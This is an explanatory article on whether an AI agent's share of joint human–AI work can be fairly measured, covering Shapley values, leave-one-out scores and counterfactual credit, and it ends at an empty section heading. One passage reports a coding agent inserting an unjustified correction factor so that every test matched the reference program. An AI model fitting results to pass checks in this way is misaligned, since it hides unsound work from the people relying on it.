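# Can the contribution of an AI agent to joint work be fairly measured?

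## What it means to measure an agent's contribution

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out a series of steps. It is usually built around a language model. Agents now write software, prove theorems and draft reports together with people. The result is joint work, which is an output that at least two parties helped to produce and that people value as a whole. Measuring the agent's contribution means finding out how much of that value is due to the agent rather than to the other parties.

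Business partners and co-authors have long had to judge how much each of them contributed. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve together and how they might share it. Measuring an AI agent's contribution is more complicated because the agent was built by a company and learned from the writing and code of many people.

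### Why the question arises now

Unlike ordinary chatbots, agents act. In an investment example from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a language model can describe strategies, while an agent can execute the trades. Developers give agents tools such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these tools help agents work with much less human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, requires systems to be able to perform most tasks independently but allows them to rely on a person for critical decisions. Much of what such systems produce is therefore joint work.

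People and AI agents already do a great deal of joint work. On GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to the company's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the September count as 110 million. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, hours of interactive agent work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

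Hours and drafts are easy to count, but they measure activity, which can be a poor guide to contribution. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a case in which a physicist supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over 12 working days and 57 sessions while it wrote about 2,100 lines of code for predicting how galaxies cluster. The agent solved ten of the 15 documented problems alone and two more with some help, but the other three needed the physicist. For 33 sessions, the agent adjusted coefficients inside a design that could not represent the physics, with errors of 8% to 86% in part of the output. A general request to reconsider the design did not help. Then the physicist named the missing physical effect and proposed a different design. The agent implemented it in one session, and the errors fell to between 1% and 2%.

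The agent did nearly all of this work as measured by sessions or lines of code, but the physicist took nearly all the decisive steps. This is only one case, and the account of who did what comes from Nguyen, who was the physicist. Still, it is hard to see how counting lines of code could have captured the redesign at all.

An AI agent can also contribute substantially to a text without writing any of it. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a student who types every word of an essay, although the AI proposed the central thesis and restructured key paragraphs. An instructor who sees only the essay cannot tell that the AI contributed.

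### Who has a claim

Nguyen's project is a convenient example because it includes all the usual claimants. The agent wrote the code. Whether anyone can measure its contribution is a separate question from whether anyone can owe a program anything. A farmer can work out how much a tractor adds to the harvest without owing the tractor a share.

The agent depends on its developer, which trained the model, wrote the software around it and pays for computing power, and on the people whose data trained the model. Some of those whose data was used have gone to court. Constantin (2026) notes in *GitHub Universe* that in September 2026 a group of coders lost a case over GitHub's coding assistant Copilot under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. The loss settles a legal claim but doesn't establish how much anyone's code added to Copilot's abilities.

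The human collaborator, here the physicist, is the most visible claimant, and the people who produced earlier work are the easiest to forget. Nguyen's agent checked each function against CLASS-PT, an established program that other physicists had written, and without it there would have been no tests to pass. Such people may also have supplied training data, but that is a different role, because the agent consulted CLASS-PT during the project itself. Nearly every kind of claimant appears in the dispute over credit that followed OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Outside mathematicians had not yet finished reviewing the claim when The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) recounted the dispute.

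### A small example

Suppose a client wants a piece of software. A programmer, H, working alone, could deliver a version worth 40, say in thousands of dollars. An AI agent, M, working alone, could deliver one worth 20. Together they deliver one worth 100. For now, M stands for the agent and everything behind it, including its developer and training data.

H and M are the contributors, or players: parties that a method treats as one unit each when it assigns shares. A coalition is any subset of the contributors, imagined as working without the others. The value function, written v, is the rule that says how much each coalition would produce:

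v(nobody) = 0, v(H) = 40, v(M) = 20, v(H,M) = 100.

Such a rule leaves the division of the value entirely open, as *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) points out.

A marginal contribution is the change in value when one contributor joins a given coalition, and it depends on who is already in it. The agent adds 20 if it works alone and 60 if it joins the programmer (100 − 40). The programmer adds 40 alone and 80 when joining the agent (100 − 20). So even in a team of two, the question "how much did the agent add?" has two correct answers.

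The difference comes from the surplus the two create by working together. Apart, they would have produced 40 + 20 = 60 in total, so the surplus is 100 − 60 = 40. Game theorists call this a Harsanyi dividend, which *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) defines as the value of a coalition minus the surpluses of all the smaller coalitions inside it. Contributors are complements if their surplus is positive, like the two shoes of a pair, and substitutes if it is negative. If H and M mostly found the same bugs, for instance, they might produce only 50 together, and the surplus would be −10.

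There is some evidence that people and agents are complements in software work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less because human review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision. Code from an agent is worth more to a firm when someone has time to check it. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

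The arithmetic doesn't determine who should get the 40. Working together raises each contributor's marginal contribution by 40, the agent's from 20 to 60 and H's from 40 to 80. The two increases are equal for any pair of contributors, however unequal they are alone. Anyone who wants shares that add up to 100 therefore has to choose a rule that the arithmetic doesn't provide. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a family of such rules, in which each contributor keeps its solo value and the members of a coalition divide its surplus by weights that add up to one. If H's weight is w, then H receives 40 + 40w and M receives 20 + 40(1 − w).

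| Rule for the surplus of 40 | H receives | M receives |
|---|---|---|
| All to the human | 80 | 20 |
| In proportion to solo output (2 to 1) | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Equal halves (the Shapley value) | 60 | 40 |
| All to the agent | 40 | 60 |

The agent's share in the table runs from 20 to 60, and people can disagree about which share is fair even when they agree on all the facts. Dividing by hours gives a result outside that range. With six agent hours to one human hour, H would receive about 14, much less than the 40 that H could have produced alone.

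The example also makes measurement look easier than it is, because it supplies the values of v. In real joint work, people observe only the 100. The 40 and the 20 describe work that never took place, so someone has to estimate them or run an experiment.

Someone also has to decide what counts as value. Nguyen's agent, for example, inserted a correction factor of 0.27 that brought every tested result within 1% of the reference program's. The factor had no basis in the theory, and the code would have given wrong predictions for a universe with slightly different properties. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the value function measures passed tests or sound physics.

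Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Tasks to Turns*, met a similar difficulty when they tried to measure the effect of human guidance. They had an AI model finish a task from its state before a human instruction and from its state afterwards, under the same conditions, and compared the results. In 409 of 506 comparisons from real users' sessions, the final quality was identical, but the computation needed to finish could be higher or lower. The guidance in those 409 cases appears to have added nothing if v covers quality alone, but that conclusion no longer follows if v also covers computation. Wang and colleagues do not claim to isolate the effect of the instruction, since the later state also includes work the agent did in between.

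### What the measure is for

People want to measure an agent's contribution for at least three purposes: to improve a system, to divide money or credit, and to support a moral or legal claim. "Fairly" means something different for each purpose, so much of the disagreement about methods is easier to follow once the purpose is clear.

A firm that wants a better team needs to know what would change if it altered the team. For H's employer, the useful figure is 60, the amount the agent adds to a team that already has H. If the agent costs less than 60, the firm gains by keeping it. The same reasoning gives H a figure of 80. The two figures add up to 140, but this is harmless because nobody is paying out the total. For this purpose, a fair measure is mainly an accurate one, which compares contributors under equal conditions and does not favour those whose work is easy to count. Shares that add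 up to the team's total can mislead the firm. The equal split gives the agent 40, so an agent that costs 50 looks like a loss, even though the firm would lose 60 by dropping it.

Dividing money is stricter, since the firm cannot pay out 140 when it has 100. The parties might ask that a fair rule for sharing treat equal contributors equally and leave nobody with less than they could get alone. Game theorists extend the second demand to groups with the "core", the set of divisions in which every coalition receives at least its own value. In the example, H must receive at least 40 and M at least 20. This test rules out the division by hours, but every row of the table passes it, so it does not settle the dispute over the surplus.

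A fair division may also get agents to cooperate in the first place. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which one AI agent must pay 1 to pull a lever so that another can leave a room and collect 10. Without a payment between them, neither has a reason to pull the lever. The net gain of 9 depends on both agents, so Hua and colleagues have the one who escapes pay the other 5.5, which leaves each with 4.5. Credit is less strictly divided than money, since a journal can name a second author without removing the first.

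Moral and legal claims raise the question of whether someone deserves something for what they did. The size of an effect may then be the wrong thing to measure. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) gives the example of a scientist who reviews a colleague's paper and submits criticisms that an AI model generated. This may be acceptable if the reviewer has checked the criticisms and can defend them. If not, nobody stands behind the judgment. A complete record of which sentences came from the model would look the same in both cases. Ye argues that such a record can serve as evidence but cannot determine whether the AI's part was legitimate, whether it should reduce the person's credit, or who is responsible for any harm.

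### Four views

People who disagree about whether the agent's contribution can be measured differ mostly on how to treat the surplus of 40. Supporters of the Shapley value, such as Hua and colleagues, average each contributor's marginal contribution over every order in which they could join. In a team of two, this splits the surplus in half. Others prefer to compare the result with what would have happened without the agent. By that measure, the agent's contribution is 60 if nothing would have replaced it, and usually less if a rival model or a hired person would have.

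Another group would record roles without assigning shares. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted research in information theory, asks authors to describe the main components they developed with AI, but not to attribute every step. It also separates the origin of an idea from its verification, so a lemma that an AI supplied remains an AI-assisted contribution after a human has checked the proof.

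The most sceptical view is that joint output has no separate parts to measure. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024) states that no single member can claim the synergy of a group, and concludes that all members should share it evenly. A sceptic can accept the premise but reject the conclusion. If the 40 belongs to neither H nor M in particular, giving each of them 20 is a convention, perhaps a useful one, rather than a measurement.

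The views also differ on who counts as a separate contributor, since M in the example could be one party or several, and on how much the scores shift with the value function or the assumed replacement for the agent. Other differences are over how easily a party could inflate its own score and what would follow if pay or legal rights depended on the result.

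## The case for Shapley values

Supporters of the Shapley value see no reason to prefer one order of arrival to the other, so they average each member's contribution over both. If H comes first, H adds 40 and M then adds 60. If M comes first, M adds 20 and H then adds 80. The averages are 60 for H and 40 for M, which sum to the 100 that the team produced.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2009. For a team of n contributors, the Shapley value of contributor i is

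φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. In a team of three, for example, i arrives first in a third of the orders, second in a third, and last in a third.

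The orders are imaginary, since H and M may well work side by side from the first day. Averaging over these orders could be just one convention among many, so the case for it rests mainly on a theorem.

### Four axioms and one rule

Shapley listed conditions that a rule for dividing value should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives the usual modern list of four:

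- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full team.
- Symmetry: contributors who make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: a contributor who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are combined by summing their values, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

A "game" here is a set of contributors with a value function. Shapley's own list had three axioms because one covered both efficiency and the null player.

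The example shows how the proof works. The value function v is the sum of three simpler games. In the first, H's presence is worth 40 and M's is worth nothing. In the second, M's presence is worth 20 and H's is worth nothing. In the third, the pair is worth 40 but neither is worth anything alone. The null player axiom and efficiency give H all 40 in the first game and M all 20 in the second. H and M are interchangeable in the third, so symmetry gives each 20. By additivity, H must receive 40 + 20 = 60 and M must receive 20 + 20 = 40.

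Every game breaks up into pieces like these in exactly one way, so the same steps determine each player's share in any game. The sizes of the pieces are called Harsanyi dividends, and the Shapley value divides each one equally among the members of the coalition that produces it.

Two parties can use the Shapley value to divide one project without agreeing on how they would divide all others. Additivity may seem to require that agreement, which they have no reason to reach, but *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms fix the shares even when they apply only to the game in question, the smaller games inside it, and the sums and differences of these.

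Hart and the economist Andreu Mas-Colell developed another derivation, which does not assume additivity. It starts from the problem that marginal contributions to the full team add up to 140 rather than 100. Hart and Mas-Colell assign each coalition a single number, its potential P, and give each member the difference that its presence makes to P rather than to v. They require only that the shares in each coalition add up to that coalition's value. The empty coalition has a potential of zero, so P(H) must be 40 and P(M) must be 20. For the pair, (P − 20) + (P − 40) has to equal 100, so P is 80. H then receives 80 − 20 = 60, and M receives 80 − 40 = 40.

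### Young's argument from monotonicity

*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982; journal version 1985) replaced both additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity, a condition that is easier to defend. It requires that if a contributor's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another with the same contributors, its share must be at least as large too. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies this condition.

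The condition excludes some rules that look reasonable. Suppose H learns new skills and now produces 80 alone, raising the team's total from 100 to 140. M still produces 20 alone and adds 60 to H's output. If the parties divide the surplus in proportion to solo output, M's share falls from 33.3 to 28. Under the Shapley value, M keeps its 40 and H's share rises from 60 to 100.

For a team of two, the proof needs only one comparison, with two equals who produce 20 each alone and 80 together. Each equal adds 20 alone and 60 to the other, just as M does. Symmetry and efficiency give each equal 40. Strong monotonicity implies that a contributor's share can depend only on its marginal contributions, so M must also get 40, which leaves 60 for H. Young extended this reasoning to larger teams by induction on the number of pieces in the game.

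This is perhaps the best argument for using Shapley values with AI agents in particular. Developers replace their models every few months, and they would have a reason to hold back an improvement if a better agent could earn a smaller share.

### Running every combination

To compute the shares, someone has to supply v for every coalition. Two contributors have only four coalitions, but the number doubles with each further contributor, so ten have 1,024 and 20 have more than a million. The usual remedy is to draw orders at random and average the marginal contributions. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a scheme that uses the exact formula for small teams of agents and random orders for larger ones. One intended use is pricing the work of agents from different providers. The scheme also subtracts each agent's running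 cost from v. If M cost 10 to run, v(M) would fall to 10 and v(H,M) to 90, so M's share would fall from 40 to 30 while H's stayed at 60.

ShapleyFlow, a method for measuring how much each component of an agent contributes, shows what the full computation involves. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced it under the name CapaBench. They divided an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection on errors. Each module ran on either the language model being tested or Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The researchers ran all 16 combinations, using the agent's success rate as v. They tested nine models on more than 1,500 tasks, ranging from online shopping to theorem proving.

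On robot cooperation tasks, the agent's score rose from 8.9% with Llama in every module to 92.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every module. Of this gain of almost 84 percentage points, the reasoning module received 38.8 points, action 31.9, planning 11.4 and reflection 1.7. In mathematics, the action module received most of the gain.

These are real Shapley values for a game in which Llama runs any "absent" module, so the shares add up to the improvement over Llama rather than to the agent's whole score. When Yang, Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the stand-in on the robot tasks, the sizes of the shares changed. The ranking of the tested models was steadier. On the reasoning module, 92% of pairs kept their order, though only 58% did on reflection, where chance alone would give about 50%.

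The researchers also used the values to choose combinations of models. In online shopping, the chosen combination succeeded on 43.3% of tasks, compared with 37.5% for the best single model. In mathematics, it scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% that Qwen2.5 achieved alone. Each module's share was measured in combinations with Llama and other modules of its own model, so it may not add as much to a team with different members.

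Human collaborators make this design much harder to carry out, because a programmer who has finished a project with an agent cannot forget it and start again without the agent. A program can attempt the same task 16 times with no memory of earlier attempts. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing an agent by replaying the log of a finished run up to that agent's first message and letting the others continue from there. The removed agent either does nothing or is replaced by a fixed reference model. An agent's share can be negative, meaning that the team does better without it on average. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments so far, and covers only teams of programs.

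### Removing one agent

Some methods that are named after Shapley do not average over coalitions in practice. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training teams of language-model agents. A planner breaks a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out with tools such as web search. The same model plays every role. During training, each agent's reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, whether its tool calls are valid and how much credit it earns for the result.

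SHARP finds a worker's credit by masking that worker's part of a finished run, leaving the rest unchanged and checking whether the answer is still correct. The credit is therefore the leave-one-out contribution, the value of the full team minus its value without that worker. *Who Deserves the Reward?* describes this as an approximation to the Shapley value, which would take too many runs to compute exactly.

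Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ most when contributors overlap or depend on each other. Suppose two workers find the same fact and either copy is enough to answer the question. Removing one worker changes nothing, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. If the answer requires two different facts, one from each worker, leave-one-out gives both workers full credit, and the scores add up to two for one correct answer. Under the Shapley formula, an agent that duplicates another's work comes first in half the orders and earns full credit in those, so Yang, Mallick and colleagues blur the distinction between the two measures when they expect such an agent to earn almost nothing.

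SHARP also doesn't directly measure the planner's contribution, because the rest of the run depends on the plan. Instead, it gives the planner the average of the workers' positive credits, multiplied by a constant. This is reasonable for training, but it doesn't measure what the planner contributed. In joint work with people, the human is often the planner, as the physicist was when Nguyen's agent needed a new design.

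As a training method, SHARP works fairly well. Its average score on four question-answering benchmarks was 32.6, compared with 30.8 for the best competing method, and the proportion of workers that harmed the result fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. The credit term is only one part of the reward, so it may not account for all of this gain. Credits can also be useful for training without adding up to the total, so these results have little bearing on whether they would be fair as payments.

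Shapley-Coop, the method of Hua and colleagues, does aim to set payments. They apply the correct formula by hand to their lever game, in which two agents share a net gain of 9, but their general procedure is different. Before acting, each agent judges whether its plan will help or harm the others and proposes a payment. Afterwards, it estimates how much less the team would have earned without it. The written formula averages this estimate over all coalitions, but the estimate is the same for every coalition, so the average is just the agent's leave-one-out contribution. In the lever game, that would be 9 for each agent, so together they would claim 18 from a gain of 9. The agents then have to reconcile their claims by negotiating over the total.

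The negotiations helped agents cooperate. In the lever game, agents that could exchange proposals but had no Shapley reasoning cooperated only some of the time, while agents using the full procedure cooperated and received nearly equal payoffs. In another game, four heroes fight a monster and earn four times as many points for attacking as for protecting or healing one another. With the full procedure, the heroes shared the work of drawing the monster's attacks. Without the final accounting step, the researchers calculated, the hero who did most of this work received about 5% to 6% too little at the two easier levels.

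Hua and colleagues also tested the method in ChatDev, a simulated software company in which language models play roles such as programmer and chief executive. They compared each role's reward with an index based on lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Across two projects with six roles each, seven of the 12 rewards fell within the index's range for that role. On one project the chief technology officer received 25% of the reward, although the top of the range was 11.7%. Even closer agreement would have been weak evidence that the method measures contribution fairly, because the index is only a weighted count of activity.

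### Reading the record of one run

Rerunning a task without one agent can also change how the other agents behave, and each rerun costs money. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids reruns by having a language model analyse the log of a single run. The analysis takes each statement in the final output that earns points under a marking scheme, traces it back to the earlier messages that support it, and finds the smallest groups of agents whose messages are sufficient. A coalition's value is the number of points its members can support by themselves. Unlike SHARP, this method applies the full Shapley formula to its value function.

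In one illustration, an agent finds the key evidence, another rephrases it, and a third draws the conclusion from the original evidence. The first and third agents each get half the credit. The second gets none, because the conclusion did not need its version.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 medical questions, each answered by a team of three agents. They ran every subset of the team to obtain exact Shapley values for comparison. Their method's agreement with the exact values was 0.81, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out scores. It used one seventh as many model calls as the exact computation. However, the agents worked on separate subproblems and did not affect one another's answers, which makes credit easier to assign than in work like that of H and M, where two fifths of the value comes from the combination.

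For workflows in which agents do build on one another's messages, the researchers had no exact values to compare with, so they corrupted each agent's output and measured how far the final score dropped. With moderate or strong corruption, the drops matched the ranking of the agents' shares well, with an average correlation of 0.87. They also found agents that contributed little content but could ruin the whole result if they failed, so an agent's share of the credit does not reliably show how much damage it can do.

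A log records what each agent supplied, but little about what the others could have supplied instead. Suppose M writes a part of the program that H could also have written. An analysis of the log would credit M with that part, whereas v(H) = 40 includes the work H would have done if M had not been there. The same project can therefore have two value functions, one based on what happened and one on what would have happened, and the Shapley formula can be applied to either.

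### Which axioms a critic can reject

Anyone who accepts the value function but rejects the 60–40 split must reject at least one axiom. Efficiency is easy to reject when nobody is dividing money. Sceptics who think the surplus belongs to neither party have a reason to reject efficiency even when somebody is dividing money.

The Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed for weighted voting in 1965, does not satisfy efficiency. It averages a contributor's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the others, weighting each coalition equally, whereas the Shapley value weights each order equally. With two contributors, it equals the Shapley value. If H can produce 100 with either of two interchangeable agents, and H alone and the agents without H produce nothing, the Shapley value gives H 66.7 and each agent 16.7. The Banzhaf value gives H 75 and each agent 25, which adds up to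 125, so the parties would have to scale the shares down before paying them.

Symmetry is the axiom that matters most in a dispute between a person and a program. It splits the surplus of 40 equally, since neither party can produce any of it without the other. But H and M are equal only in their effect on v, which doesn't measure effort, risk or responsibility. Hart mentions "weighted" Shapley values, which drop symmetry and allow unequal shares. If H's weight is twice M's, H gets 66.7. A defender can fairly reply that anyone who wants unequal weights should justify them. But when one party is a person who answers for the result and the other is a program, a critic has plausible reasons to offer. The theorem can't be used to judge those reasons, because it assumes equal treatment.

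Under the null player axiom, a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets no credit. Consider a reviewer who reads the agent's code carefully and finds no errors. The code is the same as it would have been without the review, so the reviewer added nothing on this occasion. Before the work started, though, the review had value because the code might have contained errors. Hart describes the Shapley value as an evaluation of a player's expected payoff in advance. The reviewer gets a share if v contains expected values but nothing if it contains only what happened in this run, and both calculations satisfy the axiom.

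De Clippel and Rozen (2022), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, studied what people think is fair by asking impartial observers to divide money among group members. A mixture of an equal split and the Shapley value described the observers' choices well. In the running example, any such mixture would give H between 50 and 60. It would also pay something to a contributor who added nothing, which the axiom forbids. It is doubtful that observers would be as generous to an AI agent. The experiment also does not settle which division is right.

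Additivity is the least intuitive of the four axioms. In one interpretation, given by Hart, if chance decides between two equally likely projects, each party's expected share should be the average of its shares in the two. A critic might prefer to make up for a party's poor share in one project with a better share in the other. But Young's theorem supports the Shapley value without assuming additivity. It shows that any other efficient and symmetric rule violates strong monotonicity, which means it must sometimes cut a contributor's share even though none of its marginal contributions has fallen.

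Some people accept that drawback in exchange for stability. They choose a division from the core, where every coalition gets at least its own value. But the core does not guarantee a single answer. In the running example, it allows H anything from 40 to 80. In some games it is empty. For instance, if any two of three contributors can produce the full 100, no division gives every pair 100.

The Shapley value does not always lie in the core. When H works with either of two interchangeable agents, H and one agent receive 83.3 between them, although they could produce 100 without the other agent. The core gives H everything, because the agents can replace each other. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) states the theorem that the Shapley value is always in the core if the game is "convex", meaning that a contributor never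 adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. The game between H and M is convex, so neither could do better by leaving.

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) applies a related rule, the "least core", to payments for creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content. The rule minimizes the largest shortfall of any coalition, so that no group of creators is systematically underpaid. Its egalitarian version satisfies all of Shapley's axioms except linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity. The least core is therefore a serious alternative to Shapley values for someone who cares more about keeping every group in the arrangement than about monotonicity.

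### What the uniqueness theorem takes as given

The theorem applies once the parties have settled who the contributors are and what the value function v is. *A value for n-person games* explicitly assumes that the value function adequately represents the game. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues claim only that the shares are unique once someone has chosen a graph of who supported what. They do not claim that a log has one correct graph.

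The shares also depend on how the contributors are counted. H's share can change if the agent and its developer count as two parties, or if a party chooses to appear under several names. The formula can be applied to any kind of contributor, and researchers use it to score the examples in a training set, a method called Data Shapley.

H and the agent's developer could accept all four axioms and still disagree about the result. H might argue that the client would never accept code that no person had checked, so v(M) is 0 rather than 20. The Shapley value would then give H 70 and M 30. The developer might reply that a newer version of the agent could deliver 40 alone. If the team's total stayed at 100, each party would then get 50.

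## The case for comparing with and without the agent

The main attraction of equating a contribution with the difference it makes is that H and the agent's developer can agree on the figure even if they disagree about v(M), the value of what the agent would deliver alone. The agent adds 60 to H's work whether v(M) is 0, 20 or 40. Measuring the agent's part also takes one comparison instead of a value for every coalition, and nobody has to defend a rule for splitting the surplus. This definition is also close to what people ordinarily mean by help. It is odd to say that the agent contributed to a program that would have turned out the same without it.

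An employer can also measure the difference an agent makes by giving it to some programmers and not to others. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their developers an AI assistant that suggests code. Random selection matters because developers who seek out such tools may differ from those who don't. Across 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between 6% and 46%.

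An experiment like this gives an average across projects. H's client receives only one program, and nobody can observe the same project both with and without the agent, so any figure for a single project must be inferred from other projects.

### Leave-one-out scores and difference rewards

In the example, the leave-one-out scores are 60 for M and 80 for H. They add up to 140 rather than 100 because each includes the whole surplus of 40.

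The parties could scale the scores down to 57.1 for H and 42.9 for M, so that they add up to 100. But suppose, as before, that H learns to produce 80 alone, which raises their joint output to 140. M still produces 20 alone and adds 60 to H's work, yet its scaled share rises to 46.7. It would fall again if H lost the new skills. Someone who wants to measure the difference each party makes is better off leaving the scores unscaled and not treating them as shares.

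Researchers who train teams of programs have long used scores of this kind. If every agent receives the team's whole reward, it is hard for any of them to learn whether its own action helped. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces one solution, "difference rewards", to work that Wolpert and Tumer published in 2001. Each agent's reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent. In a common version, a default action takes the place of the agent's own:

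Dₐ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ₐ, cₐ))

Here r is the team's reward, s is the situation, u is the set of all the agents' actions, u₋ₐ is the actions of everyone except agent a, and cₐ is the default action. The second term does not depend on agent a's action, so any change in that action that raises Dₐ raises the team's reward by the same amount, which is what a trainer wants.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, pointed out two practical problems. Computing the second term usually takes a simulator that can replay the situation, and someone has to choose the default action, often without a clear reason for preferring one to another. Their method, COMA, avoids both. During training, a neural network called the critic learns to predict the team's future reward, Q, from the situation and all the agents' actions. COMA then subtracts a "counterfactual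 baseline", which is the average prediction over all the actions the agent might have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

Aₐ = Q(s, u) − Σ πₐ(u′ₐ) Q(s, (u₋ₐ, u′ₐ))

The sum runs over agent a's possible actions, and πₐ(u′ₐ) is the probability that the agent takes action u′ₐ. Suppose M writes a careful patch three times out of four, giving a program worth 100, and a careless one otherwise, giving a program worth 60. The baseline is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90, so a careful patch gets a credit of 10 and a careless one gets −30.

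COMA did better than related methods at controlling groups of units in the video game StarCraft. But its credits always average out to zero (here, 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30), because the baseline is the agent's own usual behaviour. They show whether M did better than usual on this occasion, but they don't measure what the team gains by having M at all.

### What takes the agent's place

Anyone who measures M's contribution to a real project also has to choose a baseline. M's contribution is 60 only if nothing would have replaced it. If a rival model would have brought the team to 95, M's contribution is 5. If H's employer would instead have hired a junior programmer and reached 70, M's contribution is 30.

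These figures are consistent because they use different baselines. The team gains 60 from having M rather than no agent, and 5 from having M rather than the rival. An employer choosing between the two subscriptions needs the second figure and should pay at most 5 more for M. A defender of this method can fairly say that it gives a precise answer once the baseline is stated.

That is a good reply when someone has a decision to make, but it is less convincing when the parties want to settle what each of them did. M's figure drops from 60 to 5 because another company released a model, although M's work has not changed. The same can happen to H, because if another programmer working with M could have reached 90, H's contribution is only 10, and the two scores together account for 15 of the 100. Prices in a competitive market behave somewhat like this, since few buyers pay much extra for something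 they can easily replace. But credit usually doesn't work this way, and a scientist who beats a rival to a discovery by a month still gets credit for it.

### Two agents where one would do

The replacement may already be on the team. Suppose H works with two agents, M₁ and M₂, and either is enough to bring the program to 100. Like two workers who find the same fact, each agent then has a leave-one-out score of 0, although removing both would lower the result by 60.

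Chockler and Halpern discuss the same difficulty in *Responsibility and Blame*, using an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Billy's aim is perfect too, so the bottle would have broken even without her throw. A simple with-and-without test therefore implies that Suzy's throw did not break the bottle.

They solve this by counting how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the party in question. If the smallest such number is k, the party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has a degree of 1. In the team with two agents, removing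 either agent makes the other necessary for reaching 100, so each has a degree of 1/2. H is necessary from the start and has a degree of 1.

Both agents now get some credit, but the degrees are harder to use than leave-one-out scores. They don't add up to a fixed total either: the sum is 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. They also apply to events that either happen or don't, whereas joint work has a value that can be higher or lower. In the original team of H and M, the answer depends on where the parties set the threshold:

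| Outcome | H's degree | M's degree |
|---|---|---|
| The program is worth at least 100 | 1 | 1 |
| The program is worth at least 40 | 1 | 0 |
| The program is worth at least 20 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

H can reach 40 alone and M cannot, so M's presence never affects the second outcome. Either of them can reach 20 alone.

The degrees also depend on how much detail the causal model contains. If it records only who threw, Suzy and Billy each have a degree of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree is 0 and Suzy's is 1, or 1/2 if the modeller rules out the possibility that Billy throws and misses. The outcome of a dispute about M₁ and M₂ could easily depend on such a choice, for example on whether the model records which agent's code went into the final program. Computing exact degrees can also be impractical for large models. Chockler and Halpern show that it is at least as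 hard as the hardest problems in the class NP, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility a party could expect before acting, given what it knew. If ten marksmen fire and none knows which of them has the only live bullet, the one who has it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if a programmer sends ten identical agents to search different files for one bug, only one finds it, but each had the same expected contribution when the search began. Both measures leave out intentions, so they don't settle moral responsibility.

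### METR's trial of 2025

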